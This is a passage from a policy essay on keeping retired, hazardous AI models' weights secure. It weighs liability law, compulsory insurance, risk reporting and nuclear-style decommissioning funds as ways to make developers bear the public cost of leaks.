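Protection can also become unnecessary because defences have removed the danger. A model that is good only at attacking one system is harmless once everyone has replaced that system. But if a developer stops guarding a model because it is relying on DNA screening, a copy could leak and a new government could then end the screening programme. The developer should therefore keep the model's weights offline or delete them, even if the danger looks small for now.

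Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. Developers could use these reports to list the retired models they still hold and explain any cut in those models' protection, without revealing where the copies are stored.

### Making developers bear the public loss

Developers would have more reason to guard old models if they had to pay for the harm a leak caused. Current law only partly requires this. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. But a maker can defend itself by showing that it didn't put the product on the market, and a developer could argue that the thief released the stolen copy. Most claims also expire after ten years. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, with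 penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the $1.2 billion public benefit of better security in the earlier example.

Fines under the EU's AI Act can be much larger, up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million. The limit depends on the whole company's sales, so it doesn't shrink as one model ages. A fine would still have to be likely enough to affect the company's decisions.

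Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because no company could pay for them. At $1 million a life, a pandemic that killed 30 million people would cost $30 trillion. If the chance of such a pandemic were 0.1 per cent a year, the expected harm would be $30 billion a year. A developer that could pay at most $500 billion would have an expected liability of $500 million a year, or one sixtieth of the harm. If victims also had a one in ten chance of proving that the leaked model was involved, the expected liability would fall to $50 million. This would be hard to prove if the attacker ran the model on a private computer.

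The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases where a company's conduct also risked a catastrophe too large to compensate. That would help if a leak caused some minor harm first, but a leaked biological model might cause none before the catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a reason to inspect how the model is stored and charge more for poor security, even after the model stopped earning money. US nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover about $16 billion for an accident. But insurers have little data for pricing a leak, and several asked US regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

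Anthropic argues that following federal safety rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. Courts could then still find that a company had met the rules but guarded its weights carelessly. The position is notable because Anthropic could itself be a defendant, but it changes little if victims can't prove what caused the harm.

A rule that covers every developer would also remove the excuse that protecting an old model is pointless because a careless rival will let an equally dangerous one leak anyway. Anthropic's earlier scaling policy committed it to act regardless of what other developers did, but the company changed the policy because the total risk depends on several developers.

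Nuclear power offers another model for the years after the income stops. American plant owners have to set aside money for dismantling a reactor while it is still operating. An AI developer could do the same for each hazardous model. If guarding an offline copy cost $2 million a year, a fund earning 3 per cent above inflation would need

$2 million ÷ 0.03 ≈ $67 million

to pay for it indefinitely. That is about 3 per cent of the $2 billion gross profit that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for GPT-5's period. An independent trustee would have to hold the money, or the developer's creditors could claim it in a bankruptcy.
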